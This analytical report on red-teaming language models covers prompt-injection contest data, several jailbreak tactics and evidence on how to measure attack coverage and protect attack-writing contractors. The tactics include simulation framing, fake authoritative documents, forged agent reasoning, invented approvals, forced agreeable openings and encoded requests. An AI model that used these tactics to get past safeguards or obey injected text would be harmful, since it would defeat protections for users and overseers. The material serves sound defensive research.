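Forgery is far more prominent here than in the Scale and Sapienza lists, which come from attacks on chatbots. This is probably because an injected instruction sits in a document among text from many sources, so the attacker can try to make part of the document look like something else. A chatbot user, by contrast, writes in a space that the system marks as the user's.

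The most common strategy, offering a valid-sounding justification, appeared in about 51% of attempts and had a success rate of 3.5%. The most successful, forging the agent's reasoning, had a success rate of 4.3% but appeared in only about 5% of attempts. The difference in success was small, and 24 of the 27 strategies had rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. Each attempt was labeled with about four strategies on average, so the rates mostly reflect combinations of strategies.

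The labels may also be unreliable, since a language model assigned them. When Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to identify the tactics in their successful conversations, it found only 22% of the families that people had labelled, and 26% when it had the full list. That task was harder, because GPT-5 had to pick out the techniques likely to make the model comply in its next reply. But the low scores are a reason to have people check a sample of automated labels before using them to rank tactics.

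### Attacks that work in many places

According to the contest paper, "universal" attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. To find them, the organisers looked for successful attacks with very similar wording that had worked in at least three scenarios, and they found five groups.

| What the attacks had in common | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Contributors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
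| Imitated a formal document that replaced the usual rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Used formatting to make planted rules look important | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Claimed to change the model's ethical settings | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Began with an innocent document and then added commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The figure of 21 scenarios comes from one template, and one person submitted all 63 versions of it. This shows that a single template can work almost unchanged on many tasks and on models from several companies. An analyst who counted attacks without checking who wrote them could easily mistake this for evidence that many attackers discovered the same weakness.

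The organisers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had originally beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that universal attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how different models follow instructions.

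At least two other things could produce the same one-way pattern. Entrants could refine an attack on weaker models before trying it on Opus 4.5, so some of the attacks that beat it may have already beaten those models. The scenarios also differed in difficulty. Entrants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and these were probably easier ones, where any attack was more likely to work. A fairer test would compare attacks that beat strong models with attacks that beat weak ones within the same scenario, but there were only 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 to compare.

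A separate contest also produced some attacks that worked widely and some that didn't. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a competition that the cloud-computing company ran with UC Berkeley, in which 22 teams built AI attackers and defenders. The organisers grouped 1,433 winning attacks into ten clusters. Four clusters, containing 46% of the attacks, each worked in several scenarios and together covered 14 of the 21 scenarios. For example, inventing a prior approval worked on both an agent that handled expense claims and one that reordered industrial supplies. Each of the other six clusters was concentrated in a single scenario.

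Even within a cluster, small changes in wording could determine whether an attack succeeded. About 9% of Lambda's winning attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes with only one word changed. Developers should keep failed versions alongside successful ones, because the pairs show how small a change can get past the defence.

### Why the same tactics come back

The usual explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two weaknesses in how developers make models safe. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two aims against the third. For example, if the model obeys an apparently harmless instruction to begin its answer agreeably, it is then unlikely to continue with a refusal.

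The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model's safety training covers a much narrower range of text than its initial training, so the model may understand a request in an unusual language, format or encoding without having learned to refuse it in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompting methods, including a control that simply repeated each request, on 32 harmful requests. For several tactics they also changed or removed the part that should matter if the explanation is right. The results for GPT-4 were:

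| Tactic | Success rate | Altered version | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand an agreeable opening | 22% | Demand a neutral greeting instead | 6% |
| Forbid the usual wording of refusals | 25% | Reverse the rules | 0% |
| Encode both the request and the answer | 34% | Encode only the request | 9% |

These results fit the explanation, although the difference in the first comparison, seven successes against two, could be chance. Combining tactics worked much better. One combination succeeded on 94% of the requests, while the tactics in it succeeded on between about a fifth and a half of them when tested alone. The combination also succeeded on 93% of 317 new requests, so Wei and colleagues hadn't just fitted it to the first set.

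The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the encoded requests, mainly because it couldn't decode them. In 91% of cases its answer was neither a refusal nor a relevant reply. This matters for safety classifiers because they are often smaller than the models they protect. If the main model can decode a request but the classifier can't, the classifier lets it through. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

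Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, a popular attack tactic. One role-play prompt from a public sharing site worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 but on none to Claude. (The paper says that all the role-play attacks failed on Claude, but its results show one succeeding 9% of the time.) Claude also refused a harmless request when it came with these role-play prompts, so it had apparently learned to refuse the format itself. Other tactics still worked, and at least one attack succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

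Neither explanation has been directly confirmed. Wei and colleagues couldn't see what safety training the companies had used, and acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. Without that information, the mismatched generalisation explanation can become circular, because anyone can say that a successful attack lay outside the safety training and a failed one inside it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two-part account a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

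*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, on the theory that the combination is less like anything in the model's safety training. But a combination can also put more pressure on the model to comply, so its success could equally be evidence of competing objectives.

The Sapienza data don't settle the question either. Giarrusso and colleagues link goal conflict to competing objectives and encoding to mismatched generalisation, and both families had below-average success rates. These low rates aren't strong evidence against the theory, which predicts that encoding will fail on a model too weak to decode it.

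Writers found strategies they could reuse against Redwood's classifier. Limited training data explains these attacks better than competing objectives do. The classifier had only one task, so it had no conflicting goal of being helpful. Injuries that readers had to infer were presumably rarer in the training snippets than injuries described outright.

### Do attackers simply copy what works?

Tactics may also recur simply because people reuse ones that have worked for them or for someone else. A contractor who finds a successful template can change the topic and submit it again. Many of Redwood's contractors did much the same with the simple trick they had found. In the prompt injection contest, a small group of people produced most of the attacks, and four of the five universal templates each came from one person.

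Attackers can also copy from public sources. Sapienza students combined role-play with other tactics 331 times, and in 240 of those they asked the model to play another AI, as some of the best-known jailbreaks do. A family of widely shared prompts of this kind worked in 7 of 22 conversations. The ready-made triggers from published research had the highest success rate in the main table. The numbers are small, but students who borrowed an attack seem to have done at least as well as those who wrote their own.

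Vendors can produce the same uniformity through training. Li and colleagues gave all their attackers the same training, based on a list of tactics from earlier projects. When two of those attackers independently use the same tactic, they may only be remembering the training.

But copying doesn't explain why an attack works on a model that the copier has never tried. One person's template succeeded on nine models from several companies, so those models must have shared a weakness. Wei and colleagues also built new attacks from their two principles, and these worked better than the popular ones they had collected. Weaknesses in training therefore explain why a tactic succeeds, but copying probably explains much of how often it appears, so a developer can't measure a weakness by counting how often attackers exploit it.

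Lambda's contest offers some evidence that general methods matter more than memorised attacks. Teams competed first on ten public scenarios and then on 21 unseen ones. One team's attacker identified the type of scenario and chose a specialised attack for it, and the team fell at least 13 places on the new scenarios. Another team, whose attacker adapted general tactics to each target, rose at least 13 places. These are only two of the 22 teams, and all the attackers ran on the same language model, which may have led them to use similar tactics.

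A developer could test the copying explanation by dividing new contractors into two groups that can't communicate with each other, then showing one group examples of successful attacks and giving the other only the harm policy. If people working alone and without examples still used the same tactics, they couldn't have copied them from colleagues, although they might all have read about the same jailbreaks online. Using a classifier for an unfamiliar task, as Redwood did, could reduce that problem. In ordinary projects, the developer can record who wrote each attack and which examples they had seen, then count how many people used a tactic as well as how many attacks contain it.

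## What the collected attacks miss

A large collection of attacks often comes from a small group of people. In 2022, about 50 of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers wrote roughly 80% of its 38,961 attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports the same pattern in a recent contest, where 50 of the 464 entrants accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. This concentration isn't necessarily a fault, since the most prolific attackers may also be the most skilled, but it makes the number of attacks a poor measure of how many different ideas are behind them.

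### Gaps in Anthropic's data

To find out which harms the crowdworkers had gone after, Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers read 1,000 attacks, about 3% of the total, and give each one up to two of 20 tags. The five most common tags were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

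Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were less common. The instructions may have caused some of this imbalance, since the workers' task was to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and three of the top five tags mostly concern abusive or demeaning speech.

"Other" was also a common tag. The researchers had based their list of tags on published taxonomies, industry moderation guidelines and the 100 most harmful conversations in their own data, but it still didn't cover many of the attacks. They concluded that no fixed set of tags is likely to be complete.

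Some kinds of attack were missing altogether. The models' training data included some Python code, but the researchers saw no attack in which a contractor asked for a malicious program. They could have suggested such attacks in the instructions but had kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity.

Role-play attacks are also missing from the released data. Anthropic's staff found that they could get a model trained with human feedback to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character, a tactic that was later popular among the Sapienza students. A developer in 2022 who relied on the nearly 39,000 attacks to learn what attackers do would have missed one of the most popular tactics of the following years.

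### A larger collection and a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks makes better training data. It compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which each train a language model by rewarding it whenever one of its prompt injections works. Both tools attacked a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks across 385 of the tasks, while RL-Hammer found 4,282 across 187.

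The researchers then retrained Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked both versions on 40 tasks from a different benchmark. They used three attack methods that were not used to train either version, and reported results for the most successful one. That method hijacked the agent on 11 of the 40 tasks (27.5%) when the model was trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection, and on 19 (47.5%) when it was trained on PISmith's larger collection.

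He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The table also includes the attack tool they built.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE's own tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working attacks on Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Worst hijack rate after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Worst hijack rate after training on example responses | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
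| Working attacks on Llama 3.1 8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Worst hijack rate after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Worst hijack rate after training on example responses | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. But each task counts for 2.5 percentage points, so outside the first setup the two tools differ by only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. Even the first setup's gap, 19 tasks against 11, is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the two results are treated as independent samples. The researchers also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't estimate everyday risk. The experiment does show fairly clearly that thousands of extra attacks brought no visible benefit.

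He and colleagues think the main reason is repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more reward by repeating the trick across tasks. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy its variety requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. If this explanation is right, PISmith's collection covered twice as many tasks without covering more tactics, and a developer who measured coverage by counting targets would have preferred it.

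To check the explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to 32 recurring components, and another model graded from 0 to 1 how fully these components explained a set of outside attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the first two of nine checks. PIPETTE's tool, which earned an extra reward for successful attacks that its existing components explained poorly, reached about 0.60.

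PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three and gave the best defence in every setup, so size isn't harmful in itself. But it was also more varied than the others, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from variety. The tools also sampled attacks differently, and nobody checked the grading model against human judgment. He et al. don't claim that poor coverage is the only cause of the weak defences.

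*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) argues that when a vendor advertises thousands of successful attacks, buyers can fairly ask how many of them were really the same attack.

### Whether people repeat themselves too

Contractors who are paid for each success have a similar incentive to reword whatever worked last time. One person in the prompt injection contest wrote 63 versions of the same template.

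A team of people should still repeat itself less than one of these tools. The tool is a single model trained on a single reward, while contractors have different knowledge and habits, and some get bored and try something new. Hiring more people can therefore add variety that running the same tool for longer may not, unless they all have the same training or share tips. The experiment also retrained small AI agents to ignore injections rather than training a safety classifier, which may learn differently from repeated examples.

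The closest evidence from people is the 2021 experiment by Wallace and colleagues, in which the most varied collection also made the best training data. That fits the explanation by He and colleagues, but the effect was modest.

A developer could test the effect of variety directly with attacks it already has. It could pick 2,000 contractor attacks that use only a few tactics and another 2,000 that use many, with the same mix of harms in both sets. It would then train one classifier on each set and have new contractors attack both. Because the sets are the same size, any difference between the classifiers would be easier to attribute to variety than it was in the PIPETTE study.

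### Grids and clusters

The simplest way to measure coverage is to count attacks in a grid of harm by tactic by language. Suppose a developer lists 20 harms, 10 tactics and 5 languages, which makes 1,000 cells, and collects 5,000 attacks, an average of five per cell. If 4,000 of the attacks are English role-play requests, they all fall into 20 cells. That leaves 1,000 attacks for the other 980 cells, so many of those will be empty.

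Some empty cells don't matter, because the tactic makes no sense for that harm or because the harm is minor. A grid's main weakness is that it reveals gaps only among the categories on its axes. If Anthropic had drawn one in 2022 with no row for malicious code, it would not have shown whether attacks seeking malicious code were missing.

Clustering groups similar attacks without needing a list of categories in advance. A language model converts each attack into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software then groups attacks with similar embeddings. Ganguli and colleagues used embeddings to make a two-dimensional map of all their attacks and labelled the groups by hand. Some groups surprised them, including a small cluster of subtle attempts to obtain misinformation and another about animal abuse. A third cluster contained 916 attempts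 to extract personal information.

Clustering tends to group attacks by subject more than by tactic. As He and colleagues point out, details such as email addresses and account numbers can dominate a comparison of whole attacks. Two different tactics aimed at the same bank account may look alike, and the same tactic may look unrelated when it appears in an email and in a code file. Developers can reduce this problem by having a model describe each tactic in general terms and clustering the descriptions, though any mistakes in the descriptions will carry over into the clusters. Clustering also can't show that nobody tried a tactic such as role-play, because it only groups the attacks that people wrote.

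### Estimating the chance of something new

A statistical method called the Good-Turing estimate addresses what is still undiscovered. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't yet seen. For attacks, the formula is:

chance that the next success uses a new technique ≈ s / n

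Here n is the number of successful attacks so far, and s is the number of techniques that appear exactly once among them. If a developer has 1,000 successful attacks and 12 techniques appear only once, the estimate is 12 / 1,000, or 1.2%.

Removing one of the 1,000 successes at random shows why this works. There is a 12 in 1,000 chance that none of the other 999 uses the same technique. If the order of the attacks doesn't matter, the next success should use a new technique about as often.

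If the 1.2% estimate is correct, the next 100 successes have a 70% chance of including at least one new technique (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰). The estimate also gives all techniques equal weight, although a rare one may be far more dangerous than the common ones.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the same formula for deciding when to release software. It calls the formula a conservative upper bound because the estimates are slightly too high on average. In one simulation, with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true average was 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of runs. A developer gets only one run, so it shouldn't treat the estimate as a guaranteed upper bound.

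Developers can also mislead themselves by recalculating the estimate after every batch and stopping as soon as it looks low. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper bound that remains valid however often a developer checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 records of people working with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. Certifying that the chance of an unseen kind of failure was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, and certifying a figure as low as 1.2% would take many more.

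### Why attackers break the estimate

All of this assumes that each success is an independent draw from a population that doesn't change. Contractors violate that assumption whenever they learn from their last attempt. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 successes in the example are one person's rewordings of a template for a common technique. Without them, the estimate would be 12 / 400, or 3%, so the rewordings make the collection look more complete without adding a technique.

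Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Some fuzzers learn which inputs are promising, so their chance of finding a particular error rises over time. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They warn that an engineer who stops when the usual risk estimate looks low enough is "vastly misled", and might need to run the test orders of magnitude longer before the risk is actually that low. An earlier paper, *STADS* (2018), applied species statistics to software testing and reported good estimates even for an adaptive fuzzer, but described that study as preliminary.

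Testers can correct for adaptive choices if they know the probability of each choice. For example, if a program picks banking tasks twice as often as real users do, testers can give each banking failure half the weight. But nobody knows the probability that a contractor will think of a particular trick. Li, Hays and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the chance of a new failure can change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, because past attempts then contain no information about future ones. Retraining a classifier between rounds can cause such a change, since it blocks old techniques and pushes attackers to look for new ones.

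The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides techniques. The prompt injection contest's final list has 27 strategies, and even the rarest appears in more than 1,000 attempts, so the Good-Turing estimate for that list is zero. The organisers had started with over 150,000 separate descriptions. If each of those counted as its own strategy, nearly all would appear once and the estimate would approach 100%. Neither figure measures the attackers' behaviour, because both result from how the descriptions are grouped. Removing duplicates too thoroughly also inflates the estimate, because a collection with one example of each technique gives 100%.

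A better definition of "new" would depend on what the developer plans to do with the attack. Li, Hays and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures wouldn't prevent it. For a classifier, an attack would be new if a version trained on all the earlier attacks still missed it. But their method requires that something already seen never becomes new again, and a retrained classifier can start missing attacks it used to catch.

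Developers can estimate how many new techniques another contractor would find by counting the techniques that only one contractor used. Suppose 40 contractors work separately, and 30 techniques each appear in only one person's attacks. That is an average of 0.75 per contractor, so one more contractor from the same pool should add about 0.75 new techniques. Because the method counts people rather than attacks, it doesn't matter how often anyone reused a template. The estimate assumes that the contractors don't share tips and that they all face the same version of the classifier. It also covers only people like them, and criminals with more time and different knowledge may find other techniques.

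### Successes in the 2026 contest

Attackers in the prompt injection contest seem not to have run out of ideas by its end. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* plots the cumulative number of successful attacks on each model against the number of attempts, and the lines are roughly straight for all 13 models. Entrants were therefore about as likely to succeed on a late attempt as on an early one. A developer shouldn't expect another few thousand attempts on the same unchanged model to all fail.

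But a straight line doesn't show that entrants kept discovering new techniques. One person with a template that works 5% of the time could produce an equally straight line by rewording it for three weeks, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted each reworded version that worked as another success. For several models the line became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and the organisers think this may be when entrants found effective strategies and began reusing them. Successes against two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply when entrants discovered templates that worked in many scenarios and used them repeatedly.

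Entrants could also switch freely between models and scenarios, and the contest ran in waves. An attacker who had exhausted one scenario could move to an easier or newer one, which would keep the overall success rate up.

A more useful graph would plot the number of distinct techniques against the number of successful attacks. If the line flattened, either few techniques would be left to find or this group would have run out of ideas. To tell which, the developer could bring in people with different backgrounds and see whether the line starts rising again.

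### Language, culture and expertise

The contest also gives a rare recent figure on how often attackers use other languages. Only 1,550 of about 272,000 attempts, or 0.6%, switched languages or used text that wasn't in English. They succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. The lower rate doesn't show that other languages are safe, because it rests on about 30 successes and on labels from a language model. Some of these entrants were also probably using another language as a disguise rather than attacking in their own, so the rate doesn't show how well a fluent Thai speaker could attack an agent that serves customers in Thailand.

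The Sapienza attacks are mostly in Italian, but they do little to fill this gap because they came from one university course and targeted one small model. Developers can cheaply translate English attacks into many languages, as Anthropic did with its synthetic training data. Translation helps a classifier recognise familiar requests, but it can't add local slurs, rumours and coded phrases that never existed in English.

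Even within one country, attackers may differ from the people who will use the product. All of Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers were in the United States, and 115 of the 324 completed a survey about themselves. Of those, 94 were white, ten were Black and one was Hispanic. None of the respondents was under 25, and about two-thirds had a degree, compared with a third of the US population. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues couldn't test whether people from different backgrounds wrote different attacks.

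Direct evidence on how culture affects attacks is mixed. In the STAR study, people outside the targeted group objected less often to indirect references, so they may also be less likely to write them. Attackers from the targeted group were no more successful than other attackers, but that comparison didn't measure whether they found different weaknesses. A developer would have to compare the content of the attacks to find out.

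Gaps in expertise are harder to notice, because an attack that needs specialist knowledge may never occur to the people writing attacks or designing the grid. The 2026 ExpGuard tests suggested that some guard models miss specialist harms, yet none of the practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had brought in specialists from outside computer science. Ganguli and colleagues suggest letting workers mark any attack that requires expertise to evaluate. The developer could then send the marked attacks to specialists and recruit people who know the subjects where many attacks are marked.

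### Assigned quotas

A developer can fill gaps like these most directly by assigning each contractor a quota, such as 20 attacks in Portuguese that ask for malicious code. Anthropic would probably have received some attacks involving code in 2022 if it had asked for them. STAR's assigned instructions steered attacks in this way but didn't widen coverage overall.

Automated projects already use a similar method. In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a guard that decides at each step whether an AI agent should continue, ask the user a question or stop. They classify violations along four dimensions with 12, 10, 10 and 8 categories. After each round of training, they look for categories that have too few examples or where the guard makes many mistakes. Language models playing various attackers then write new cases for these categories, and a reviewing model checks them. The resulting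 guard beat other open guards across five benchmarks, but its training method was also new, so the result doesn't show how much the targeted examples helped.

Choosing categories by error rate as well as by number of attacks is a good idea for contractor projects too. A cell with three attacks may need no more if the classifier catches everything like them, while a cell with 500 may still need work if the classifier often misses similar attacks.

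Assigning every attack by quota has drawbacks. A quota can cover only the harms that the developer has thought of, and Anthropic's reviewers tagged many attacks "Other", which suggests that it could leave out a lot. People can also fill a quota with rewordings, so that the grid looks complete even though each cell contains a single trick. Someone who must write about nerve agents without knowing any chemistry will probably produce weak attacks, and the classifier's success against them could be falsely reassuring. Quotas may also push people towards subjects they find distressing. For this reason, Anthropic encouraged its workers to choose topics within their own tolerance, which is hard to combine with a strict quota.

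Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list of harms with open exploration. A developer might assign 70% of the work and leave 30% open, then add a category to the list whenever several open attacks don't fit it. The assigned work could specify the harm and language but let contractors choose the tactic, since a list of tactics is likely to go out of date sooner than a list of harms. Requiring attacks from at least five people for each important combination of harm and language would also make it harder to fill a quota with one person's template. If too few contractors are willing or able to work on a combination, the developer should recruit more people for it instead of raising the quota for existing contractors.

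## Protecting the workers and handling the data

Some assignments are hard to fill because of what they ask people to write. Unlike a content moderator, who reads abuse that somebody else wrote, a contractor who writes attacks has to think up the abuse and keep trying different wordings until the model produces abusive text too.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay from Microsoft Research, breaks the job into three steps. The worker plays an offender, such as a harasser or a terrorist, invents a plan that this person might follow, and judges how harmful the model's answer is. Other workers play a vulnerable user, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for diet advice. Playing a role convincingly can take research. One participant in *AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, read white supremacist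 blogs to learn how their writers use language.

Reviewing conversations carries a burden that writing attacks doesn't, because the people in them may be real, whereas an attack writer knows the person is invented. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

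### Why playing the offender might do harm

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that taking part in harmful exchanges with a model carries a risk beyond those of watching them. Its main explanation is moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. It also cites the distress people feel when they see themselves as falling short of who they ought to be. For example, a contractor who is very good at getting a model to produce racist text may start to worry that the skill reflects something bad in their own character.

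Most of their evidence comes from other kinds of work. US veterans who killed someone in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who hadn't, even after researchers accounted for each veteran's exposure to violence. Some actors who played seriously ill patients for medical trainees began to notice symptoms like the ones they had acted out in their own daily lives. Killing a person is very different from typing to a chatbot, so the findings on veterans may not apply to contractors.

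A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments is a closer comparison. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. They knew she wasn't real but still showed signs of stress. The stress was weaker when they could communicate with her only by text, which is how most contractors interact with a model. The experiment makes it plausible that contractors would feel some distress, but stress during a session is very different from lasting illness.

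*AURA* has more direct evidence. In the summer of 2023, its researchers surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or elicited harmful content, and interviewed 22. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red teaming. Participants described moral injury, intrusive thoughts and feeling constantly on guard. Getting better at making a model produce harmful text could make them feel worse about themselves.

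The averages in *AURA* are milder than these accounts. Sleep quality averaged 3.46 out of 5, between "fair" and "good", and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point scale. Pendse and colleagues draw on this study and on press reports when they write that red teamers suffer nightmares and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Some clearly do, but the survey doesn't suggest that this is typical. Most respondents were moderators or labellers, so the averages don't describe red teamers in particular.

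Crowdworkers may be worse off than this sample. About 78% of the survey respondents were full-time employees, and their companies helped the researchers find them. The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, while most of the sample spent 30 to 40. Across the whole sample, people who worked longer without a break from such content tended to sleep worse (correlation 0.43). That doesn't prove that long sessions caused the bad sleep, but shorter ones are a simple precaution.

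### What Anthropic did in 2022

Before collecting attacks, Anthropic interviewed people who had looked after the safety of content workers at large technology companies. It then used different protections for its attack writers and its reviewers.

| Protection | Attack writers | Reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific warnings about the content | Yes | Yes |
| Control over what they saw | Chose their own topics | Saw a preview and could skip the conversation |
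| Pay by the hour | Only the few hired through Upwork | Yes |
| Shared Slack channel with the researchers | None described | Yes |
| Wellbeing survey | None described | Yes |

The company also encouraged people to take breaks, go for a walk, limit their hours and alternate with less harmful tasks.

Ganguli and colleagues thought reviewing attacks was riskier than writing them, because reviewers read harmful conversations they had no part in writing. Pendse and colleagues worry more about writing. Both concerns are reasonable, since writers have more control over what comes next but also more reason to feel responsible for it. A developer could compare the two jobs by randomly assigning willing workers to write or review attacks on the same subjects, then surveying them during the project and a few months later.

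Anthropic's survey asked reviewers to rate how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The averages were 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 0.24 for afraid, compared with 1.73 for attentive and 1.33 for active. Some reviewers added that the tasks were fun.

These results are encouraging, but they come from 49 responses by 15 people. An average of 0.31 means the scores add up to about 15, which could come from fifteen 1s or from three 4s and a 3, with the remaining responses all zeros. The survey was optional, and the researchers sent it through the Slack channel they shared with the reviewers. Anyone who had quit in distress was unlikely to answer, and people who filled it in soon after a task couldn't report effects that appeared later.

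Ganguli and colleagues write in their main text that red team members enjoyed the task, and Pendse and colleagues repeat this. However, the survey Ganguli and colleagues describe covered only reviewing, so it doesn't show how the Mechanical Turk workers felt about writing attacks.

### What data workers report

The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes much worse conditions. The union's Alphabet branch and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for work, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Just 23% had health insurance from their employer, so many would have needed another way to pay for a therapist.

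The survey covers many kinds of data work, including rating search results, and doesn't treat people who write attacks separately. The organisations behind it campaign for better conditions, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to take part. Its findings are compatible with Anthropic's because Anthropic asked how people felt after a particular task, while the union asked about the job as a whole. A worker can enjoy an afternoon of reviewing and still have no insurance, training or certainty of work next week.

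Poor working conditions are not new in this industry. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported on outsourced workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. The Communications Workers of America argues that conditions in the United States now resemble those that researchers have documented in poorer countries.

In 2026, The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* reported, based on a WIRED investigation, that hundreds of people had worked on a Meta project called Cannes, managed by the contracting company Covalen. The workers created accounts with false ages, posed as teenagers, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI about subjects such as suicide, drugs and sex. They copied the replies into spreadsheets. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, also from 2026, reports that one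 round in August 2025 involved more than 45,000 prompts.

*Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a former worker on Meta's project told WIRED of having "seen a lot of things I wish I hadn't". Former workers were also uneasy about sexual prompts involving minors, and about whether the replies could be legally sensitive material. Meta defended the project as safety benchmarking, but Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, said a months-long effort using accounts that posed as children went beyond normal industry practice.

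Accounts from a few former workers can't show how common distress was among hundreds. But the case shows a risk that wellness advice doesn't address. The companies under test didn't know about the project, and a contractor hired through an outside firm can't easily find out whether the client has checked the law and those companies' terms. The client should check both before work begins and tell contractors in writing what it found.

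### Protections that fit the job

Pendse and colleagues borrow most of their proposals from other professions and do not report testing them on red teamers. The proposals include two practices from acting: de-roling, a routine for leaving a character behind after a performance, and debriefing, in which performers talk about how a role felt. A contractor working from home could use a separate computer profile and alias for attacks, and close both at the end of each session.

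Conflict photographers learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more, sleeping badly or missing deadlines, and cut back on disturbing material when these appear. Contractors paid per attack would lose income by doing the same, so this is realistic only if the client pays for their time or has other work to offer. Having both harmful and milder projects available would help. Pendse and colleagues also recommend varied assignments, because social workers with repetitive caseloads tend to burn out.

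Some red teamers in the *AURA* study sent prompts from a prepared list. One found this reassuring because they could think "okay, I didn't come up with this". A developer that pays people to invent attacks can't rely on lists, but it could supply the harmful requests and ask contractors only to disguise them.

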